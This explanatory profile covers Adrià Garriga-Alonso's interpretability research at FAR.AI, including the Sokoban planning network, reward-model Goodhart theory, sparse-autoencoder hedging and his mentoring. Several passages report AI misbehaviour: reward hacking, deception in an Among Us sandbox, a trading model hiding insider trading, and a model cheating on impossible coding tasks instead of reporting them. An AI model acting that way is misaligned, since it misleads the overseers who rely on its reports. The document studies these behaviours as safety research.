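# Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR.AI and as a mentor of interpretability researchers

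## What was Garriga-Alonso's position at FAR.AI?

Adrià Garriga-Alonso is a machine-learning researcher who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network, at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He left in December 2025 and now works independently. He wrote much of his published work with junior colleagues, some of them from MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. In a good part of that work, he and his co-authors ask whether researchers are right when they claim to have found the mechanism behind a network's behaviour. FAR.AI's profile of him, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, lists ten papers, seven of them under interpretability. Four of those seven cover ways of finding or checking mechanisms in language models and similar networks, and the other three cover networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

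### Career

Garriga-Alonso has a BSc from Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and an MSc from Oxford, both in computer science, according to his student page at Cambridge. His Cambridge PhD, under Carl Rasmussen, was on Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single number. The "prior" is the distribution one assumes before seeing any data. In his thesis, *Priors in finite and infinite Bayesian convolutional neural networks*, dated 1 December 2021, he argued that almost everyone still used the same bell-shaped prior that Radford Neal had introduced in the 1990s. He measured what weights look like after ordinary training and built new priors from the measurements. He found that priors in which neighbouring weights vary together greatly improved image classification but did not reduce the cold-posterior effect, a symptom of something wrong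 in the model or in the inference.

After Cambridge, he worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The list of his forum posts, *Adrià Garriga-alonso*, includes four from December 2022 on causal scrubbing, a method for testing interpretability claims, and the main one appeared under Redwood's name. FAR.AI named him in its research report in November 2023. He therefore moved to FAR.AI between those dates, probably in the first half of 2023, since the earliest paper on his FAR.AI profile is from July of that year.

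FAR.AI now describes him in the past tense but gives no leaving date. Two other sources together suggest that he left in December 2025. According to an interview in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his AI safety job "in December". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking that a company really runs the language model it advertises, still gave his affiliation as FAR AI in November 2025.

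Only two sources give an affiliation for Garriga-Alonso in 2026. MATS's mentor page, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, lists him as "Independent". The version of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), *Sparse but Wrong*, in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning gives his affiliation as "MATS Research". That label more likely refers to the program through which he and Chanin worked together than to a new job.

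### FAR.AI and its research

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in July 2022. Gleave has been chief executive throughout, and Berzins was chief operating officer and is now president. The organisation was small when Garriga-Alonso arrived. In its end-of-year overview, *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it reported twelve full-time staff, five of them technical, and thirteen papers. It also ran workshops for machine-learning researchers and a shared office in Berkeley, FAR.Labs, which had about forty members and included MATS among its tenants.

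FAR.AI picks research agendas that are too large for a single academic or independent researcher and not commercial enough for a company. It starts several at once on a small scale, then puts more people and computing power into those that go well. This approach left room for a scientist to start his own line of work.

In 2023 FAR.AI's agendas fell into three groups: robustness, value alignment and model evaluation. Its best-known result, in robustness, was that Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to an opponent who exploits particular weaknesses. The value alignment agenda sought better ways of learning from people what they want a system to do. Interpretability made up half of model evaluation, which FAR.AI divided into "black-box" tests of a model's behavior alone and "white-box" tests of its internals. FAR.AI regarded white-box tests as more powerful and harder to use.

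Interpretability never became FAR.AI's main focus. Its *2024 Year in Review* lists work on planning in neural networks among the highlights of a year with twelve papers, along with an attack that removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a study of whether larger models are more robust. In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave described a research programme that included planning, lie detectors for AI systems and attacks on existing defences. FAR.AI now introduces itself under the title *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*.

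### What "leading" meant

FAR.AI gives Garriga-Alonso's title as Member of Technical Staff, while MATS calls him a former Research Scientist. Neither title implies that anyone reported to him, so it would be too broad to say that he led interpretability at FAR.AI. AI organisations give the first title to engineers and scientists of very different seniority. An older version of the staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, has sixteen technical staff, and thirteen of them, including him, have that title. The same list includes a Technical Lead, Aaron Tucker, and a Head of Engineering, Lars Yencken, but no head of interpretability.

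The older list also includes Stefan Heimersheim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field from January 2025, lists him at Apollo Research and Garriga-Alonso at FAR.AI. The older list must therefore date from after that, so Garriga-Alonso still had the ordinary title near the end of his time at FAR.AI. Heimersheim's inclusion also means that FAR.AI had at least one other established interpretability researcher of the same rank. He stayed until February 2026, according to FAR.AI's profile *Stefan Heimersheim*.

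The best evidence of his position is FAR.AI's November 2023 report, *2023 Alignment Research Updates*, which credits people by name for each project. Nora Belrose led the team behind the tuned lens, a tool that translates each layer of a language model into a guess at the next word. Mohammad Taufeeque and Alex Tamkin developed codebook features, which restrict a network's internal representations to a limited set of codes. These were the finished interpretability results, and Garriga-Alonso is not named on either. FAR.AI named him on two projects that had barely begun, one on how networks learn to plan and one, with others, on why the Go programs are vulnerable to the attack.

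"Led" is a fair description of Garriga-Alonso's role in the planning project. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. Garriga-Alonso is first on the 2024 workshop paper, *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban*. The fuller account, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, lists Taufeeque first and Garriga-Alonso last, after Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive. The sequel, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Interpreting learned search*, also lists Taufeeque first and Garriga-Alonso last, with Tucker, the Technical Lead, in the middle. Both papers give Taufeeque and Garriga-Alonso as the two contacts. Author order is weak evidence about who had which idea, but here it agrees with the 2023 report and with the profile, in which FAR.AI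 sums up his job as "understanding what learned optimizers want".

He also led scholars as a mentor at MATS, a registered nonprofit since 2024 that runs cohorts with a ten-week research phase in Berkeley. Each mentor has a "stream", a research theme and a few scholars who work on it under the mentor's guidance. Garriga-Alonso explains in his notice to applicants, *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, that he takes two scholars, settles on a joint project with them by the middle of the second week, and then meets them weekly to deal with problems and set the next goals.

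### Learned optimizers

An optimizer is a procedure that considers many options and picks the best by some criterion. Training a neural network is optimization, because the training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that the network scores better. The network that scores best could also be one that searches, although people usually think of trained networks as only reacting to their inputs. Such a network would compare possible plans while it runs and act on the one it rates highest. It is called a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

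The danger is that training can reward the wrong goal. For example, if a delivery robot's network learned in buildings where the parcel shelf always stood beside a red door, it may have learned to plan routes to the shelf or to red doors. Both networks would get perfect scores in training, and no test in a similar building would distinguish them. In a building with the red door elsewhere, the second network would plan just as competently as before but go to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A network that doesn't plan would more likely blunder about, which is easier to notice and usually less harmful.

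In a short December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* (Garriga-Alonso, 2023), Garriga-Alonso called planning the most likely source of existential risk "without human intervention", though by no means most of the total risk. His argument relied on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different long-term goals share some intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. If an AI system plans for the long term and nobody knows its goal, there is reason to expect it to take those steps. The argument holds only if training produces search, the search serves a long-range goal, and that goal differs from the intended one. He said that people had discussed the worry for years with very little empirical work, and he wanted to find out whether any of it happens in practice.

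Garriga-Alonso planned to build small networks with a known reward inside, test whether interpretability tools could recover it, and apply the tools that worked to more realistic networks. Planning was so easy to find in the first toy networks that he came to think them unrealistic. Language models had the opposite problem, because it seemed hard to probe for their goals, "whatever they are". So he turned to Sokoban, where the goal is clear and where researchers at DeepMind had already trained a network that solves more levels when it has more time to compute. The project continued after his alarm about AI had faded. By November 2025 he was arguing, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, that current models mostly do what their developers intend.

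### Circuits, ablations and probes

If a network's behaviour is not enough to determine what it is planning for, researchers have to look inside it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internal parts. A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describes a very ambitious goal of completely specifying the network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. In practice, researchers study one narrow behaviour at a time.

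Suppose a language model with a hundred components reads "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Someone claims that ten of the components do the task, with a few detecting that "John" occurs twice and the others copying the name that occurs once. Those ten components and the connections between them are the proposed circuit.

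One can check the claim by switching off the other ninety and seeing whether the network still outputs "Mary". Switching off a component in this way is called ablation. The crude method sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many sentences. But the rest of the network may never receive such values in normal use, so it can break down for reasons unrelated to the claim.

Resample ablation, also called an interchange intervention, uses real values instead. One runs the model on a different sentence, say "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom threw a ball to", records the values of the ninety components, and pastes them into the run on the first sentence. If the claim is right, the model should still answer "Mary". If its answer shifts towards "Anna", some of the ninety carried information about the name, and the proposed circuit is incomplete. One can also do the reverse, pasting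 in the values of the ten circuit components from the second sentence and leaving the ninety unchanged, in which case the answer should change to "Anna".

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. If the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and the circuit alone gives it 78%, the circuit is faithful on that sentence, but at 45% it would not be. Researchers often compare the probabilities of all the predicted words, not just one, using the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The score also depends on the type of ablation and the test sentences, so the same ten components may score better or worse if either changes.

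A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to read a concept from the network's activations, the numbers passing through it as it runs. For example, one could train a probe on a few thousand IOI sentences to tell whether the repeated name came first or second. If it succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it. To find out, one has to change what the probe reads and watch the output. Probes can also pick up the wrong concept when two tend to occur together. Garriga-Alonso now offers this to applicants as a research problem, because the directions his team found by hand in the Sokoban network had much more causal effect than those it found with probes.

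## What did the FAR.AI team find inside a network that plans?

Garriga-Alonso and his FAR.AI colleague Mohammad Taufeeque found that a small network trained to play Sokoban stores the route it will push each box along, and that changing the stored route changes its moves. They then worked out much of how the network builds the route. It is less clear whether this process counts as search, or how much it reveals about the network's goal.

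The contribution statement in the first of the two main papers lists findings rather than people, so outsiders cannot tell who ran which experiment. MATS's entry for the paper by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues identifies only one of the seven authors, Maximilian Li, as a MATS alumnus.

### A small network with a known goal

The project began in February 2023 with a network that solved mazes, according to the forum post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The network filled in dead ends until only the right path remained. It was technically a learned optimizer, since it could connect any two points, but it could do nothing else. The team needed a network with richer behaviour that was still small enough to analyse.

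In Sokoban, a player on a grid pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In training, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019. Its three layers run three times per move, hence the name DRC(3,3), and it carries memory from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The network applies the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square, and these mostly pass information between neighbouring squares. The training was "model-free", meaning the network received rewards but was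 not given the rules of the game or a planning procedure. With 1.29 million parameters, it is about a hundredth the size of GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers often study.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and their colleagues trained and released their own copy of the network. It solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels but only 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones. As Guez's team had found, it did better when given time to think by being shown the starting position several times before its first move. Six of these thinking steps raised its score on medium levels to 81.3%. The extra time seems to have prevented greedy play. On levels that the network solved only with thinking steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without them and the fourth one sooner. However, thinking steps also made the network fail 2.2% of levels that it had previously solved.

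### A plan that one can read and change

Better play with more time suggests planning but does not prove it. The first paper defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, which the network represents causally if researchers can read those actions from its activations and change the actions by editing what they read.

For the first condition, the team trained a probe to predict whether a box would leave each square and in which direction. The probe scored 86.4 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. It predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The plans the team decoded with the probe also became longer and more accurate as the network took more thinking steps.

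To test whether the plan influences the network's behaviour, the team edited the activations to encode a different move, using 24,000 data points from standard benchmark levels. The edit produced the intended move 49.3% of the time on average, and it worked for at least one alternative move in 82.5% of positions. This shows that the plan influences behaviour, but the average success rate leaves room for a better interpretation of how the network encodes it.

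### Pacing

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which loses 0.1 points a step and leaves the board unchanged. According to the team, circling gives the network more time to compute, and training rewards it for doing so.

The team recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most of the cycles started within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network played the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. Its plans were worse than usual when a cycle began, with an F1 of 51 against 68 at comparable moments, and they improved faster during the cycle than at other times.

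To test the role of training most directly, the team trained new versions of the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks did so instead of circling, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. The cycles that remained may be accidents. The benefit of thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of two billion training steps. On medium levels it later faded slowly, perhaps because the network had learned when to pace and no longer benefited from the extra time.

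### How the network builds a route

In the follow-up paper, Taufeeque and colleagues mostly stopped using probes and inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found that many channels, which they call path channels, hold the plan in a very simple form. For example, a high value on a square in a "box-down" channel means that a box on that square will move down.

Suppose a box's planned route is two squares down, then two squares right. The box will move down from the first two squares on the route and right from the next two. The network stores this route as high values on the first two squares in a box-down channel and on the next two in a box-right channel.

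The network builds a route from both ends. Its first layers, which take in the board, put short pieces of route at the box and at the target, and plan extension kernels then lengthen them. From the box, a forward kernel spreads "down" to the square below, where a box pushed down would arrive and could continue. From the target, a backward kernel spreads "right" to the square on the left, from which the box would have to come. Other kernels add turns by passing activation from the box-down channel to the box-right channel. These turning kernels are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it. In the example, the two pieces meet at the corner. The team compares these kernels to a transition model, the part of a planning program that works out where each action leads.

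Targets and obstacles produce signals that cancel the activation, so the route ends there. Without these signals, the "right" piece would extend past the target.

If a route runs into a wall, the wall square gets a strongly negative value. The same kernels that spread positive values along a route then spread the negative one back to the last fork, where another direction can take over. The team tested this on a 20×20 level by forcing the values beside a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They also tested moments from 512 levels where part of a plan had collapsed beside a negative square. When they removed the negative value, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels for moves about to happen. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in those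 channels.

One of those uses is choosing between good routes. The box in the example could equally go right first, so its starting square has high values for both "down" and "right". The channels for different directions inhibit each other, so a small lead grows until only one direction is left. This mechanism is called winner-takes-all. On the level the team built for this case, "down" won. When they set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

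Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions. The network keeps the later move in a separate long-term channel, where it doesn't compete with the earlier one, and transfers it once the first box has passed. Other channels turn the box's route into the player's path, and a last group picks the next move.

### Tests of the account

If the path channels hold the plan, wiping their memory should lower the solve rate far more than wiping the memory of other channels. The team tested this by replacing the chosen channels' values with those the network would have computed from the previous position alone. On medium levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare groups of equal size, the team also tried 37 path channels picked at random, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. So the path channels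 hold most of the plan, though the others matter too.

The team also changed moves by editing the channels directly and compared the results with those from the earlier probes. The percentages are the share of 10,000 moves that the edits managed to change:

| What the edit changes | Hand-identified channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Player movement | 53.2 | 20.7 |

The difference is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the player. The team thinks this is because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, and editing those does nothing. Even the better figure for the player is low, partly because the player's channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box. The team had also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions that each ideally stand for one concept, but found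 nothing interpretable that single channels did not already show.

The account also helped the team fix a failure. The network had trained on 10×10 boards, and on a 40×40 level its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve the level. The main text of the latest version of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, a factor of 1.2 worked and 1.4 sent the plan into a loop.

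Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The same solution therefore seems to recur, at least for this design and this game.

### The Cambridge study

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied another DRC(3,3) at about the same time. They counted a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Garriga-Alonso is the fourth of the paper's five authors, and the first three were at Cambridge.

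The Cambridge group's probes were close to FAR.AI's, but its causal test was different. The group built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's memory to make it take the long one. Edits to the last layer worked in 98.8% of levels when the player had to take the detour and in 80.6% when a box did. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. In its first paper, the FAR.AI team considered its own test more rigorous because it used thousands of positions from difficult levels, while the Cambridge group used 200 handmade levels of each kind. Each set of 200 came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs. But the Cambridge group had to steer a whole game to its solution, which is harder than changing one move.

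Based on how the decoded plans grew, Bush and colleagues also proposed that the network searches from boxes and targets at once. The FAR.AI sequel gave stronger evidence by identifying kernels that extend routes in both directions. The two groups trained their networks separately, so their agreement adds some support for the idea, even though they share an author.

### Is it search?

A reader of the team's 2024 announcement on LessWrong, *Pacing outside the box*, asked whether the network used its extra time to search or just to analyse the current position more thoroughly, as a deeper network would. The team could not then rule out the latter. In the revised first paper, they listed the lack of explicit search among their findings, with low confidence. They had also looked for signs that the network assigns values to different plans and found none.

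By the sequel, the team had changed its view and described the values in the path channels as similar to a value function, the part of a planning program that rates the options. But these values do not measure how good a route is in the way the training reward does. In one experiment, the team wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes only because they tend to connect first.

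In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues define search as optimization over plans. The network meets only part of that definition. It builds several pieces of route, abandons those that fail and resolves conflicts square by square, but nobody has found it comparing two complete plans for the whole level. It also handles each box separately, without a single representation of the whole board after each push. The slides refer to "sort of a value function". The title of the published paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), mentions neither search nor a value function, though the 2025 title had both.

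The team also has no label for 21 of the network's channels and cannot say what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Sometimes a tiny change, such as moving the player by one square, alters the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### What the work says about goals

The team now presents the DRC as proof that there are learned optimizers that act in an environment. Whether one agrees depends on how much one thinks a network must compare plans to count as an optimizer.

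The team has shown less about the network's goals. The researchers knew from the start that the network was trying to put boxes on targets, and they used that knowledge to label the channels. They did not carry out Garriga-Alonso's 2023 plan to hide a goal in a network and recover it, nor did they test a network that had learned the wrong goal. The network's preference for routes that connect first is a real departure from the training reward, but a harmless one, and the team exposed it by editing the network's memory. Reading the path channels shows where a box will go on the current level, but not what the network would pursue if two goals that agreed in training conflicted.

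It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of how small language models commit early to a word that comes later, points out that both FAR.AI papers concern networks trained for planning, not a pretrained language model. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in the Qwen-3 language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and found piecemeal abilities, with different circuits for different tasks. The DRC, by contrast, uses one mechanism on every square, partly because its design applies the same weights everywhere.

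Other researchers have since built on the Sokoban work, mainly through the Cambridge paper. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the Cambridge paper's probes to four larger recurrent networks with one to eight layers. The shallower networks planned less within each move but caught up over several moves, and all four solved nearly the same share of levels. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tested whether AI agents could rediscover the Cambridge findings, including the gradual refinement of plans and the growth of routes from both boxes and targets.

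## How did Garriga-Alonso mentor junior researchers, and on what?

During the Sokoban project, Garriga-Alonso also supervised early-career researchers, most of them outside FAR.AI. In the best-documented case, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, he came up with the idea and advised three mentees, who did the programming and ran the experiments. His other work with junior co-authors included a proof about how chatbots are trained and a game of deception between language models. By the end of 2025, he no longer thought most of this kind of research was urgent, and he has changed the projects he offers newcomers accordingly.

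### Supervision

Garriga-Alonso meets weekly with his two scholars and helps them over Slack or in short calls between meetings. He explains in his notice to MATS applicants that he puts both scholars on one project because a pair can keep each other motivated and get much more done than two people working with him separately.

He looks mainly for scholars who iterate quickly and are skilled at software engineering. Iterating quickly means thinking of several explanations for a result, devising experiments that would tell them apart, and running them. He still asks for engineering skill now that AI systems write much of the code, because someone who can spot and fix weak code ends up with less of it and runs experiments faster. He says anyone who wants to do "lots of theory" is not a good fit.

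This preference comes from his PhD on Bayesian machine learning. In his essay *Two rules for good research taste* (2025), he recalls spending years mastering the subject and understanding only at the end why it would never work. He now distrusts any approach that requires a lot of mathematics before it has impressive results, and any result that appears only in the limit of infinite numbers.

Thomas Kwa recorded his experience as a mentee in a public diary, *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, which covers three weeks in November and December 2023. Kwa was already working with Garriga-Alonso and applied to MATS during those weeks. One of their projects concerned KataGo, a Go program. They wanted to characterise its planning by switching off parts of the network until it chose the worst move instead of the best. Early runs looked promising because a small set of changes seemed to be enough. Kwa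 then plotted the moves and found that the network was simply playing in the top-left or bottom-left corner. The work had taken about 14 days by then, and Kwa wished he had checked sooner.

Kwa turned to a method for finding circuits, and Garriga-Alonso went on holiday. Ten days later Kwa wrote that his mentor was still away and that he could not make sense of the benchmark code in a reasonable time. Two days later he had one benchmark running. The delay was short, and Thanksgiving and the MATS applications account for part of it. Kwa had also listed six projects at the start, which probably slowed him down.

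Garriga-Alonso appears in the journal once, when he asks what happened to some experiments on Goodhart's law, from which he expected "pretty neat concrete results". Kwa answered that he wanted to prove something first, and within days he had sketched a proof. The paper they later published together is mostly theory.

### The mentees

Co-authorship does not prove mentoring, and only some of the papers make clear whether Garriga-Alonso mentored his co-authors. The clearest evidence is in *INTERPBENCH*, the benchmark mentioned above, where Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) state that they produced it in the Winter 2023–24 MATS cohort "with mentorship from Adrià Garriga-Alonso". That covers Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and Kwa, who had received offers from both Garriga-Alonso and another mentor, Alex Turner.

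According to Gupta and colleagues' paper, Garriga-Alonso proposed the initial idea, gave advice throughout and did the final editing. Gupta implemented the training algorithm and ran the evaluation, Arcuschin did the statistics and wrote the first draft, and Kwa supplied early code.

The evidence that he mentored others is weaker. David Chanin and Tomáš Dulka wrote their joint paper with him in MATS, but its acknowledgments do not name a mentor. Garriga-Alonso very probably was the mentor, since he is the last author and the only one from an established safety organisation. Satvik Golechha wrote the deception paper with him, and Maximilian Li, a MATS alumnus, worked on Sokoban, but there is no statement about who supervised whom in either case.

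### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. A developer first trains a reward model to predict how highly people will rate an answer, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model makes mistakes, which the language model may learn to exploit. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

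E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here E[U] is the average score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence stays small if the two models give the same answers with similar probabilities.

Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its real quality and an error. Whether the penalty protects quality depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The distribution of a variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a model whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε. If quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly raise it. The average score can therefore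 grow without limit while the answers hardly improve, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. For example, suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, which gives an average of 1.5. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. They score 1,500 on average, so they raise the overall average by 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the new model instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 answers, the average rises by the same 15 at a divergence of 0.0003. Raising the threshold further can make the KL penalty as small as one likes.

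This fails with a light tail. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−x), each of the two changes produces a divergence of about 10, because the extreme answers were originally so rare. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises average quality without limit.

The main theorem shows that bad models exist close to the original, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The authors thought it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow during ordinary training, in which case quality could grow too. They were more worried about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value, because a model can then raise its score further by making its rare errors more extreme.

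They also checked real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model scores that roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. A search for strings with extremely high scores also found none that would be useful for gaming the reward. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02.

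This was puzzling because earlier research had found that language models get worse when they are optimized too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent. If only answers of middling quality, with V between −1 and 1, have any error, then the very highest scores all go to middling answers, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa had found a counterexample like this in the second week of November 2023 and noted his disappointment in the journal.

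The theorem is about a limit, the kind of result Garriga-Alonso later warned newcomers against. A real reward model accepts a finite number of texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This objection weakens the theorem less than it weakens most such results, because the example shows that large finite scores are enough to produce the effect. The theorem still lacks an example of a reward model in use that has such scores.

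### Feature hedging

The other main result is about sparse autoencoders, the tool that had revealed nothing new in the Sokoban network. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations from a limited number of directions, called latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that when there are fewer latents than concepts, and the concepts are correlated, the latents blend them.

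Their simplest case has one latent and two concepts, which we can call "animal" and "dog", with perpendicular directions. "Animal" is present in 25% of inputs, and "dog" is present in 5%, always together with "animal". The latent should learn only "animal", but in the experiment it learned "animal" plus about a quarter as much "dog".

This happens because training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction. A pure "animal" latent has no error on the 20% of inputs with some other animal but misses the whole "dog" part on the 5% with a dog, for an average error of 0.05. Tilting it a quarter of the way towards "dog" adds an error of about 0.011 from the other animals but cuts the error from dogs to 0.028. The total falls to about 0.038, so training pushes the latent towards the mixture. A researcher who used this latent to detect animals would get stronger readings for dogs, and one who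 used it to steer a model towards animals would also push it towards dogs.

The direction of the mixing depends on the correlation. The latent picks up a negative amount of the second concept if that concept tends to appear when the first is absent, and it learns the first concept correctly if the two are independent. A stronger penalty on the number of active latents can prevent the mixing when the concepts are weakly and positively correlated, but not in the "animal" and "dog" case.

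Chanin and colleagues then looked for hedging in autoencoders trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new ones now cover. In the Gemma tests, they did so at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at 4,096 and below. In one case, after a latent for web page style sheets was added, the old latent that shifted most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets.

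More latents reduce hedging but worsen another fault called absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a latent for American cities might not respond to Detroit. The two faults push a general latent in opposite directions, so the authors tried to balance them in a design with nested groups of latents. The faults nearly cancelled out in a toy example. On Gemma, the best balance improved several benchmark scores but not all, and the authors do not expect one setting to suit every concept. The evidence for hedging is solid in the toy cases, but the idea that it explains why sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple probes is still a conjecture.

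### Mamba and Among Us

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (2024) adapted existing interpretability methods to Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer design behind most language models. It recovered part of the circuit for indirect object identification, which is some evidence that the methods also work on other designs.

In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had language models play a text version of a party game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), they used linear probes and sparse autoencoders to look for the deception in the models' activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses 6,464 statements from games in the same sandbox.

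### A change of mind about alignment

While at FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso wrote an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. He said that humanity would probably lose control of its future "if things remain this way". He also said that AI systems would soon be designing their successors, and that nobody knew how to make them pursue human values or simply stay helpful.

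In his essay of 25 November 2025, Garriga-Alonso argued that the danger had mostly not appeared. Developers had trained models harder on rewards, and the models had become better at doing what developers intended. In a well-known test, a model acting as a trader used inside information and hid it, but he thought its managers' messages encouraged this. When clearly told not to, the model almost never did this. He also pointed out that models' written reasoning was mostly honest and had never shown a plan to take over, and that the models were not yet clever enough to hide one. He thinks that models learn what is good from human text, that a little further training brings this out, and that each aligned model can then help align the next.

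He called himself "not fully convinced", described the essay as a bit ranty and asked for counter-evidence. He also wanted the obvious safety work to continue. According to Transformer, he said he quit his job because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

Readers on LessWrong gave him plenty of counter-evidence. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and repeatedly received invented ones, even after asking for real ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document and got a quotation that the model could not have read there. He called it a reliability problem but said it shifted his view a little. Another cited Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks despite an instruction to report them instead. This is harder to dismiss, because his argument relies on models behaving well once they know what people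 want.

A third objection was that only a sufficiently capable system benefits from seeking power, so the absence of power-seeking in weaker models is poor evidence. He replied that today's models have learned the argument for seeking power and write freely about other bad ideas, so some sign of power-seeking should have appeared by now.

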